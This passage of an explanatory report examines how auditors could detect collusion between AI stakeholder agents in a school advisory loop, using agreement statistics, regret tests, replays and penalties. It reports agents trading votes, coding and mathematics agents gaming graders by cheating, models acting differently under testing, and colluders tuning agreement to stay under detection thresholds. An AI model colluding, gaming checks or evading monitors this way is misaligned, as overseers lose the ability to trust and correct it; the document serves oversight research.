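An advisory loop could easily produce similar zeros. To look for traded votes, an auditor might need to match the AGL's central ledger with the local logs of a parent's agent and a teacher's agent, which different companies may have built. If one log identifies lessons by title and the other by number, the auditor's program will find no returned favours. A good safeguard is to plant a few known trades in a copy of the logs and check that the program finds them.

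## How much can a long log prove?

With years of votes and bug-free software, an oversight agent can use the log to show beyond reasonable doubt that two agents' votes are connected. The log can't prove that the agents colluded, because an unrecorded influence on both could always have produced the same votes. Modest collusion can also take far more decisions to detect than one family's loop would ever produce.

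### A hidden cause can explain any pattern

In the earlier example, a mixture of easy and hard lessons could fully explain why the parent's agent and the institution's agent agreed so often. An explanation of this kind exists for every possible log. Let $P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the probability that $n$ agents cast a particular combination of votes. Now imagine a hidden variable $\lambda$ whose value is a complete list of votes, one for each agent, and which takes each value with exactly the probability $P$ gives to that combination. Each agent looks up its own entry and votes accordingly. Given $\lambda$, every vote is certain, so one agent's vote adds no information about another's:

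$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda)$$

Averaging over $\lambda$ gives back the original probabilities, which completes the proof. The same argument applies to a series of decisions. If $\lambda$ lists every vote of a school year, it also reproduces returned favours, sudden changes, and closer agreement on the decisions that matter.

*A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* shows that, in general, a hidden variable that makes the observations independent exists exactly when those observations have a joint probability distribution. Votes in a single log always have a joint distribution, so such a variable always exists for them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a related claim about the physical world, that correlated events must have a common cause if they can't influence each other. According to *On Reichenbach's common cause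 principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, one can typically extend a probability model to include hidden events that would serve as such causes. So if a developer blames an unknown common cause for two agents' matching votes, the votes alone can't refute that explanation.

The hidden cause could itself be collusion. Two agents could agree on a list of votes in August and then follow it separately all year, which also fits the proof.

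### What weakens the argument

The proof shows that a suitable cause exists mathematically, but not that it is plausible. If the log records each lesson's full description, the agents' policies and their model versions, the auditor can account for all of these. If excess agreement still remains, any innocent cause must be something else that reached both agents.

Assumptions about how the cause works also narrow the possibilities. One theorem in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* covers causes that affect two observations equally. Let $m(\lambda)$ be the probability that each agent approves a lesson, given the cause $\lambda$. Both then approve with probability $E[m^2]$, compared with $(E[m])^2$ if their votes were unrelated. The difference is the variance of $m$, which can't be negative, so such a cause can make two agents agree more often than chance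 but never less often. If two copies of a model with identical policies keep disagreeing more than chance predicts, a shared quirk that affects both equally can't explain it. The theorem is less useful for agents with different policies, since the same educational game might appeal to the parent's agent and put off the teacher's.

An intervention can prove more than a log. Suppose an operator tosses a coin before each lesson to decide whether two agents can see each other's past votes. No feature of the lesson can depend on the toss. If the agents agree on 76% of lessons when they can see the votes and 70% when they can't, and the difference is too large to be luck, then seeing the votes caused it. This wouldn't prove collusion, because one agent may have learned something from the other's objections.

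Evidence from outside the votes can settle whether there was collusion when statistics can't, as text messages did in the wrestlers' case. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a similar approach in US price-fixing cases, where a court may infer a conspiracy from parallel behaviour "plus" something else that tends to rule out independent action.

Researchers can disagree about whether a simulation shows collusion even when they have a complete record of it. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel re-examined the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues had used. Den Boer and his co-authors concluded that the simulations did not sufficiently support the claim that such programs systematically learn to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026)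 also notes that some apparent collusion may arise because programs have explored too few alternatives.

### How many lessons it takes

In the version of the example that accounts for lesson type, the auditor expects the two agents to agree on 70% of lessons and observes 76%. How long does the log have to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation? Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest pair and wants an 80% chance of catching a pair whose true rate is 76%. If each lesson counts as a separate draw, the required number is approximately

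$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30} + 0.842\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.24}}{0.76 - 0.70}\right)^2 \approx 345.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The table applies the same formula to harder cases. The last column assumes one lesson per school day, or 180 a year.

| What the auditor tests | Lessons needed | School years |
|---|---|---|
| One suspected pair | 345 | 2 |
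| All 10 pairs in a loop of five agents | 660 | 4 |
| All 1,225 pairs in a loop of fifty agents | 1,300 | 7 |
| One pair, with random noise added to votes | 6,800 | 38 |
| One pair that colludes on a tenth as many lessons | 36,000 | 200 |
| One pair, with both noise and rarer collusion | 680,000 | 3,800 |

Searching through many pairs requires a surprisingly small increase in log length. If the auditor tested ten pairs at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of pairs. The log then has to be only about twice as long for ten pairs as for one, and about four times as long for 1,225.

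Rare collusion is much harder to detect because the number of lessons required grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess. If the agents collude on a tenth as many lessons, the excess falls from 6 points to 0.6, and detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many lessons.

The auditor needs far fewer lessons if they know where to look. Suppose colluding agents always agree on the lessons covered by their deal. An excess of 0.6 points then means the deal covers 2% of lessons, because it raises agreement on those lessons from 70% to 100%. If the auditor could pick out these lessons in advance, nine of them would be enough, since honest agents would agree on all nine only 4% of the time ($0.7^9$). A log of 450 lessons would contain about nine. Duggan and Levitt had this advantage in sumo, where they could use the eighth win to choose which bouts to examine.

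### Privacy noise

Privacy can be expensive in a different way. One method for protecting individual votes is to flip each recorded vote at random a quarter of the time. Two votes that agree still appear to agree if the program flips both or neither, which happens 62.5% of the time. Two votes that disagree appear to agree if it flips exactly one, which happens 37.5% of the time. The expected agreement rate becomes

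$$0.70 \times 0.625 + 0.30 \times 0.375 = 55\%,$$

and the observed rate falls from 76% to 56.5%. The 6-point gap has shrunk to 1.5 points, so the auditor needs about 20 times as many lessons.

Even so, flipped votes are more useful to an auditor than vote totals, which, like the anonymous skating scores, hide who voted alike.

### When more data doesn't help

The figures in the table are probably too low. Lessons come in runs, such as two weeks on fractions, and agents that agree on one lesson in a run are likely to agree on the next. If lessons come in groups of ten and agreement has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many lessons, or about 655 instead of 345. The table also assumes that the auditor knows the 70% exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from separate comparison lessons, they need about 680 of those and another 680 from the log.

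Pooling decisions from several loops would give a larger sample. Uchoa and colleagues plan to test their design with thousands of students at a time and millions of decisions a day. If one company's parent assistant and another's school assistant were paired in 200 loops, they would produce 36,000 shared decisions in a school year. But the pooled result would describe the two products in general, and wouldn't show which families' loops the collusion had affected.

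A longer log can rule out luck, but it also makes the test more sensitive to any error in the baseline. With 36,000 lessons, the test would flag an honest pair 80% of the time if the true expected agreement were 70.6% instead of the assumed 70%. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.02 between honest agents' votes would be enough to cause that error. Measured correlations between models judging the same item are often 10 or 20 times as large.

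A clean log doesn't prove much either. If the pair agreed on exactly 70% of 345 lessons, the auditor could rule out an excess of more than about 4 points with 95% confidence, but not collusion that added only 0.6 points.

### Most alarms could be false

Nobody knows how common collusion would be in real loops. Suppose it occurs in 1% of them, and an operator runs the test, with its 80% chance of detection and 5% false-alarm rate, on 1,000 loops. It flags 8 of the 10 loops with collusion and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. Only

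$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 14\%$$

of its alarms are right. If 10% of loops had collusion, 64% of the alarms would be right.

A stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, would need about 880 lessons for one pair instead of 345, but 89% of its alarms would be right even if only 1% of loops had collusion. The operator could also repeat the original test on new lessons from the flagged loops. A loop flagged both times would have a 72% chance of containing collusion, provided that luck caused all the false alarms, because a false alarm caused by a shared model would happen again.

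An oversight agent that tests a growing log every month at the ordinary 5% significance level will eventually flag an honest pair. To avoid this, it would have to set a stricter threshold for each test, and it would then need a longer log to detect collusion.

### Testing for missed profits

An auditor can also check each seller separately for missed profits, because a cartel member passes up profits that it could make immediately by undercutting its partners. This check doesn't require determining whether two agents' choices are connected. Hartline and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test for pricing programs.

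In one of their examples, two sellers offer similar goods, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. Buyers value each good between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and buy whichever gives them the better deal, if either is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers instead charge 0.60 and 0.65, the first earns 0.169 per round instead of 0.159. But while its rival charges 0.65, the first seller could earn about 0.176 by cutting its price to 0.50. The difference of roughly 0.006 is the seller's *regret*.

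The test uses a stricter version called calibrated regret. For each price that the seller charged, the auditor works out whether a different price would have earned more in those same rounds, and adds up the gains:

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right], \qquad u_t(p) = (p - c)\,x_t(p)$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $c$ is the seller's cost, $x_t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price $p$, and $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another. If the seller learns to compete, $R$ should approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

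A colluding seller can pass a simpler test that compares its earnings with those from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that recognises buyers who value both goods at less than 0.5, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else a collusive 0.66. It earns more than it could with any single price, so it shows no regret on the simpler measure. Calibrated regret detects the collusion because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

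Passing the test shows that a seller responded roughly as well as it could to its market, assuming some plausible cost. A seller can fail without colluding, because a badly designed program also misses profits. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to hold sellers to this standard anyway, because good pricing programs are readily available. Sellers can also pass when their prices move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

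### What the test needs

For every round, the auditor needs the price charged, the quantity sold, and the probability the program gave each possible price. The probabilities help the auditor estimate what would have happened at other prices. If a program charges a certain price 5% of the time and sells 0.4 units whenever it does, the auditor records $0.4/0.05 = 8$ units for those rounds and zero for the rest, which averages 0.4 units per round. In the original version, the program had to try every price occasionally.

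*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement. A seller may have good reasons to avoid a price, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For a price the seller never tried, the refined test assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, which are the sales at the next lower price it did try. The seller passes only if its regret is low even on this pessimistic assumption, so missing information counts against it.

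The guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. For $k$ price levels, a maximum price $\bar p$, a tolerated regret $r$, an error probability $\alpha$ and a smallest probability $\underline\pi$ for any price in use, it holds once

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

With three price levels, a maximum price of 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, a minimum probability of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5.1 million rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

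A colluding seller can also pass if the auditor doesn't know its costs. In 100 simulations of a million rounds each, the two sellers from the example used simple learning programs that usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, which would fail a threshold of 0.006. If the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3, the estimate would be about 0.003, which would pass. An honest seller with that higher cost might charge 0.60.

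Even with unlimited data, we can judge only what happened, not the program that produced it. Hartline and colleagues prove this with a program that secretly tosses a coin before the first round and then either colludes forever or competes forever. If it competes, the log looks clean however long it gets, although the program was just as likely to collude. A stakeholder agent could do the same, so a clean log from one family's loop is little evidence of how the same agent will behave in another family's loop.

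### Could an auditor ban influence altogether?

Forbidding agents from conveying any useful information to each other through their behaviour, which might seem simpler, is incompatible with a broad class of good learning programs, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) show in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*.

A simplified version of their proof uses one program with three possible actions, which earn 1/2, −1 and 0 per round in the first half of $T$ rounds and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half. No single action, repeated in every round, would earn more than zero overall. A program with no calibrated regret has to choose the first action throughout the first half, which earns it $T/4$. It can repeat that action at most $T/4$ times in the second half, because beyond that it would have earned more by replacing every use of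 the first action with the third. It must choose the second action in the remaining rounds, so it ends up with at least $T/4$. This is more than any fixed action could earn, so the program's changing choices must carry valuable information about its environment.

The full proof replaces the changing environment with a second learning program that gradually shifts from one action to another. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is a worst case and may not represent typical markets, but it is still a reason not to treat every sign of mutual influence as suspicious. They recommend testing outcomes and looking more closely at shared suppliers and pooled data. Stakeholder agents that learn from earlier rounds will probably influence each other's votes too, even if all are honest.

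### Votes have no prices

The test for missed profits is hard to apply to an advisory loop. A seller's payoff depends on its price, its sales and one number the auditor doesn't know, its cost, whereas the payoff of a parent's agent depends on an entire private policy. If the auditor may assume whatever policy fits best, every agent passes, because any set of votes would be sincere under a policy that favours exactly the lessons the agent approved.

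The auditor could instead read the policies and check whether each vote follows from its agent's policy. But policies often give only a rough idea of how much a result matters. If the family's policy includes a preference for less screen time before 6 PM, the auditor still can't tell how much mathematics the family would give up for it.

Even an auditor who knew the payoffs would learn nothing from many of the votes. In a five-agent loop with a simple majority and coin-toss voting, one agent's vote changes the result only 37.5% of the time. On the other decisions, the agent's regret is zero because its payoff is the same however it votes.

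If a loop merges votes by a fixed formula, an auditor can recalculate what it would have recommended if an agent had voted differently. This is an advantage over markets, where an auditor needs experiments to learn how much a seller would have sold at another price. The recalculation doesn't work where the negotiation agent has discretion, and it can't show whether the tutor would have followed the other recommendation.

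### What the log leaves out

The calculations so far assume that the log contains everything relevant. But the AGL's ledger doesn't show the reasons for votes, so an auditor without the agents' private logs can't tell whether two agents rejected a lesson for the same reason.

The ledger could also lack an innocent explanation for a sudden change in agreement. Uchoa and colleagues' examples of events that the system would report include new, revised and expired policies, but not updates to an agent's language model. If an update moved both agents to more similar models and raised the correlation between their votes from 0.20 to 0.56, agreement in the earlier example would jump by 11 points without any contact between them. A change-point test would find the date of the jump, but the ledger would not show its cause.

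Some votes in the ledger may be missing or may not be new. To keep the loop fast, the design allows agents to reuse recent evaluations, prepare likely decisions in advance, and time out if they take too long. If an agent reuses one stored evaluation for ten lessons, those ten votes should count as one piece of evidence. Slow agents may also drop out more often on complicated lessons, where disagreement is most likely. Emergency bypasses leave no votes to compare.

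Agents may also coordinate through channels that the loop doesn't log. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that privacy rules and other legal constraints limit central logging when agents belong to different organisations. Even a complete set of messages may not reveal collusion, because text can carry content that a reader cannot detect.

Finally, the loop's advice can change which lessons appear in the log later. Suppose the tutor responds to frequent rejections by reducing hard lessons from half of the total to a fifth. The honest agents in the example agree on 82% of easy lessons and 58% of hard ones, so their overall agreement rises from 70% to

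$$0.8 \times 82\% + 0.2 \times 58\% \approx 77\%.$$

An auditor who kept the old baseline would see an excess of 7 points and might suspect a deal. Comparing lessons of the same type would correct this, unless colluding agents had caused the shift.

### Colluders who know the test

Agents that know how the auditor calculates excess agreement can try to stay below the threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such adaptation as an open problem in controlling collusion and cite evidence that language models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

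With a 5% false-alarm rate and an expected agreement rate of 70%, a pair can agree on roughly

$$1.645\sqrt{0.21\,n}$$

more lessons than expected before the test flags it. That is 14 extra agreements in a log of 345 lessons and 143 in a log of 36,000. A pair that can read the log and count its own agreements could stop just below the limit each time. The share of lessons on which it can safely collude falls from 4% to 0.4% as the log grows, but the total number of deals keeps rising. If the pair saves those deals for the decisions its principals care about most, 143 of them could matter a great deal.

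## What could designers change so that collusion shows?

A log only records how agents voted under one set of conditions, so designers can change the conditions to see how agents would vote under others. They can also change what the loop records and what happens to agents that break its rules. No published trial seems to have tested these changes on an advisory governance loop. The strongest experimental result is about enforcement and comes from a simulated market.

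### Replaying decisions with an agent isolated

Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors replay past episodes with some agents isolated or some communication removed. In this loop, the parent's agent and the institution's agent would each vote without seeing the other agents' votes and messages, as in the isolated vote described earlier.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may vote differently in a replay even if nothing has changed. The auditor needs two replays, one that changes nothing and one that isolates the agents. If the pair agreed on 76% of lessons in the log, 75% in the unchanged replay and 70% in isolation, then isolation accounts for the 5-point drop between the two replays.

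A gap between the log and the unchanged replay can also suggest that the replay is incomplete. If the unchanged replay had produced only 70% agreement, it would probably be missing something that affected the original votes, perhaps a conversation outside the loop or a model version that the company has since retired.

Replays can also produce far more data than the log contains. A school year has only 180 lessons, too few to distinguish 76% from 70% reliably. But an auditor can replay each lesson 20 times under each condition, which gives 3,600 pairs of votes for each. A 5-point gap would then be nearly five times its standard error. That would be enough to tell whether isolation matters for those 180 lessons, though not for next year's lessons.

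A fall in agreement shows that something in the withheld material made the agents vote alike more often, but the influence may have been innocent. The auditor can narrow down the cause by restoring the material one part at a time. If agreement returns to 75% when the agents see past votes again, and restoring messages makes no further difference, the past votes caused the extra agreement.

Someone can then read the lessons where the votes changed. Five percentage points is about nine lessons out of 180. If the parent's agent went against the family's policy on most of them, and each time favoured something the school wanted, a deal becomes much more plausible.

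If agreement doesn't fall, the auditor can rule out only deals that depend on the withheld material.

### Why agents act differently alone

Isolation can easily change more than the auditor intends. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

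One sentence in the team instructions caused the cheating, rather than working in a team. The instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. An auditor who isolates a stakeholder agent should therefore keep every other instruction the same, including any description of how the loop uses the agent's votes.

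An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. In experiments, after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. These experiments concern cheating by individuals rather than collusion, but they support the more general warning in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

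### Replacing an agent

Replacing one agent can help an auditor tell whether agents agree because they share a model or because they made a deal. The auditor needs to change the agent's model and its memory separately. If the parent's policy is run on a different model with no memory of earlier rounds, agreement should fall whether it came from a quirk of the old model or from a deal that the old agent remembered.

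| Replacement for the parent's agent | If a shared quirk causes the extra agreement | If a remembered deal causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no memory | It stays | It falls |
| Different model, no memory | It falls | It falls |
| Different model, original memory | It falls | It may stay |

These predictions are for pure cases. A different model may share the quirk, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A deal in the policy could survive all three replacements. Memory may also carry over imperfectly. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. The 70% rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent had only its predecessor's written notes.

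Any new model will change some votes, so the auditor should check the other pairs. If the replacement agrees less with every agent in the loop, it probably just votes differently. The auditor should also look at the remaining agent's votes separately, because in Cahyono's experiments that agent often kept accepting unverified work after joint acceptance had stopped.

These replacements are safest in replays. A live replacement would give the family a representative it didn't choose, and the new agent might learn to collude.

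### Varying who can communicate

An operator can also vary contact between live agents at random. But randomising each lesson separately can miss collusion if agents have memory. They could make a deal on Monday, when they can see each other's votes, and honour it on Tuesday, when they can't. Agreement would be high on both days, so the comparison would show no effect.

Randomising whole loops avoids this. An operator with 200 loops could hide past votes from the agents in 100 of them, chosen at random, for a term. A difference in agreement rates between the two groups would show that access to past votes affects agreement, but not which families' agents had colluded.

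If the loop allows messages, the operator could compare three groups: one with no extra channel, one with an extra public channel and one with an extra private channel. If agreement rises equally with both kinds of channel, the additional communication explains it, but if it rises only with the private channel, secrecy matters. *Colosseum* tested a private channel but did not compare it with an extra public one.

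Some families would pay for the experiment by losing useful compromises for a term. The operator also can't close channels outside the loop.

### Test lessons with a known answer

For most lessons, nobody knows how an honest agent should vote. The exception is a lesson that violates a hard constraint of the agent's principal, because the only correct vote is to reject the lesson.

Suppose a family bans any lesson that requires a webcam. The auditor writes 40 pairs of lessons that require one. The two versions in each pair are identical except that one serves a known priority of the teacher's, such as practice in giving presentations. If the parent's agent approves 3 of the 40 neutral versions and 12 of the 40 that serve the teacher's priority, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The family's softer preferences don't explain it well either, because the ban is a hard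 constraint and should override them.

The agent might still have a quirk that makes it overrate presentations. Running the same pairs on a copy with no memory would help check this, since the copy should also overrate them if the cause is a quirk, but not if it is a remembered deal.

Eighty test lessons would make up nearly a third of what the agent saw in a school year, so most should run in replay. The operator would have to withdraw any live test lessons before the tutor could teach them. Agents may also vote more carefully if they suspect a test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that concluded researchers had planted its mathematics problems to test its alignment. The article describes this guess as correct, but also reports that nobody had set out to test whether the agents would cheat. Agents may therefore suspect a test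 when there is none.

### Changing the rules and the record

Changes to the loop can make collusion harder to sustain or leave better evidence of it. The table lists five such changes and their likely drawbacks.

| Change | Privacy | Delay | Lost negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal votes until all are in | No cost | The loop waits for its slowest agent | Agents can't adjust to each other within a round |
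| Hide past votes from agents for a month | Slight gain | None | Agents can't quickly learn what others object to |
| Let an auditor open justifications | The auditor may see a family's reasons | Only when the auditor opens one | Agents may explain themselves less frankly |
| Use a different model for each agent | More companies handle private data | The slowest model sets the pace | Little |
| Run the oversight agent on a separate model | Another company may see the whole log | None, because it works afterwards | None |

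The case for sealed votes comes from auctions. In an open auction, bidders can signal to each other and immediately punish anyone who breaks a deal. Idowu and colleagues explain that a sealed bid lets a cartel member undercut its partners before they notice. Stakeholder agents in the AGL already vote privately and simultaneously, but if they can read the votes afterwards, they can still check whether their partners kept their promises. Hiding past votes from the agents for longer would make this harder. The auditor should still see every vote immediately, because when skating officials hid judges' names from everyone, they also made collusion harder to study.

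Sealed justifications would let families keep their reasons private most of the time. Each agent would store its reason in a form that an auditor could open only under set conditions, such as an alert from the oversight agent or random selection. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits as well as triggered ones, so that agents can't predict when they will be audited.

Suppose two agents trade votes on ten lessons a year. If the auditor opens 5% of decisions at random, the chance of opening at least one of the ten is

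$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%.$$

Opening 20% of decisions would raise this to 89% but also expose four times as many of the family's reasons. Even then, the auditor might not recognise the trade, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any vote.

Agreement between agents is easier to interpret when they run on different models or have distinct roles. Qiu and Gill chose tutoring roles that overlap as little as possible, because similar agents would rarely disagree in a meaningful way. But variety may not prevent collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which variety reduced collusion between language-model agents, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that simulated companies running on different models colluded about as much as companies running on the same one.

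The oversight agent should use a different model from the voters, since judge models tend to favour answers from models like themselves. Idowu and colleagues would also have different teams tune the agents and set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

### Rules that carry penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules work better when agents face consequences for breaking them. In their simulated Cournot market, two companies each decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Each company could make one of the products more cheaply. The agents running the companies couldn't exchange messages but could see each other's past output. They could collude by dividing the market, with each company leaving one product to the other.

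The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules about competition. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program without a language model checked output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The penalty rules were public, and each agent saw its own status and its rival's in every round. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, 15 for each of six pairings of models.

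| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Enforcement had a large effect, and average collusion fell in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed results. Collusion fell between two Grok-4 Fast agents but rose between two GPT-5 Mini agents. With 90 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the ban's effect on severe collusion ranges from a 20-point reduction to a 9-point increase, so the ban may have helped a little.

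The size of the enforcement effect is harder to interpret, because the program penalised much the same behaviour that the researchers used to measure collusion. With the costs and demand in the study they replicated, a competitive company would put about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. A company that put more than about 84% into one product would reach the "severe" level. The program also fined companies for specialising and sent the agents notices to "diversify across commodities". Companies that spread their output to avoid fines would score as less collusive even if they didn't compete much harder. Total profits fell by about 16%, but partly because of the fines, so the drop doesn't show how much customers benefited.

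The experiment didn't test the notices without fines, so the improvement could have come partly from reminding agents every round how to behave. Of the 90 enforced runs, 81 included at least one warning or penalty, but no companies were known to be honest, so the experiment can't show how often such a program would punish honest agents.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

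$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, $S$ is the expected size of that penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. If an auditor catches 5% of vote trades, the penalty has to be at least 20 times the gain from one trade. Stakeholder agents have no profits to fine, so an operator would need to give them a score or threaten to suspend them. A score could encourage collusion if agents can raise it by agreeing with each other.

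### What reports achieved without enforcement

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions prohibited cheating. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture claimed that conjecture permanently.

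The Next Web reports that the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one of them found that it could turn an unproven conjecture into a trivial statement by redefining mathematical symbols. The automatic grader accepted the result and added it to the library, where other agents could study the method. Within about 27 minutes, agents had used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, 5% joined in after first following the rules, 24% reported or opposed the cheating, and 62% never noticed it. So 24 of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating objected to it, although nobody had told them to. Some tested the flaw themselves before reporting it, and several proposed sensible fixes, such as checking that the final theorem matched the original conjecture.

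These reports did not stop the cheating. The agents had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and no human read their complaints during the run. The reports helped the researchers understand the flaw afterwards.

Warnings can be more effective if they come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the shared record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The DeepMind grader had already accepted the false proofs, which may partly explain why some agents ignored the objections.

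Rejecting a violation doesn't fully stop it from spreading either. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them in the record. An oversight agent should therefore send details of a suspected trade to humans and not publish them to the other agents.

DeepMind researchers argue that taking away legitimate channels encourages agents to build hidden ones, according to The Indian Express. They propose attractive, monitored channels with graduated penalties. The open library did let agents discover the fraud, but the press accounts describe no comparison with a closed system or with agents that could enforce rules, so these proposals remain untested.

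Stakeholder agents would probably catch less than the mathematical agents did. Anyone could inspect a false proof, but a parent's agent can't tell whether the teacher's agent has voted against a policy that the parent's agent isn't allowed to read.

### Tested measures and proposed ones

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and suggest how to adapt each for AI agents. They did not test these adaptations, and the experiments they cite cover only some of them.

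- **Sanctions** have the most support. Besides the Cournot experiment, Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which penalties for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion between simple pricing programs.
- **Leniency and whistleblowing** are mostly proposals for AI agents. In the EU's case against truck makers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A loop could similarly spare the first agent to report a deal, but agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing.
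- **Monitoring and auditing** includes replays, isolation and random audits. Researchers have tested detectors on experimental groups, but not a complete audit of an advisory loop.
- **Market design** includes sealed moves, delayed information and varied models. Studies disagree about whether varied models help.
- **Governance** includes independent oversight, rotation of agents and trials in simulation before real use. The case for these rests mainly on human institutions.

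Some of the measures work against each other. If an operator cuts communication, agents may have no way to report a deal. If the operator rotates models often, the auditor loses the long record needed to spot a pattern.

Who can apply these measures depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish three situations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share agreed rules, or agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. A school that supplies all four stakeholder agents is in the first situation and can replay or replace any of them. If families and regulators bring their own, the school is at best in the second and needs an agreement with each provider before it can replay or replace that provider's agent.

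Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify their situation, choose controls that suit it and recognise the limits of their influence. They make no policy recommendations, and the publication doesn't commit the government to any action. Their analysis excludes people who break the agreed rules themselves, so it wouldn't cover a parent who writes a vote trade into an agent's policy.

### After an alarm

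An alarm should prompt a person to investigate. The reviewer could first check for software errors and recent model updates, then replay the suspicious decisions, and open private justifications only if the pattern remains. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar progression, from closer scrutiny after a weak warning to restricted communication, then sanctions when confidence is high. The operator also needs enough reviewers. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than humans can intervene.

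Suspending an agent during the review would be a serious step because, if collusion is rare, most alarms could be false. The family would lose its say in its child's lessons, while the school would lose very little. Treating the two suspected agents' votes as one would be milder but would still halve the family's influence. An advisory loop rarely needs either measure immediately, because the tutor can ignore a doubtful recommendation. By default, the loop should keep counting both votes and tell the tutor that they may not be independent.

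The operator should pay for the replays and any temporary replacement agent, since it chose the detector and its threshold. Charging families to clear their agents would be hardest on the poorest and would leave the operator little reason to reduce false alarms. Families should also be able to see the evidence, explain their policy and appeal to someone outside the school, because the school has an interest in the outcome, particularly if the accused agent often objects to the school's lessons.
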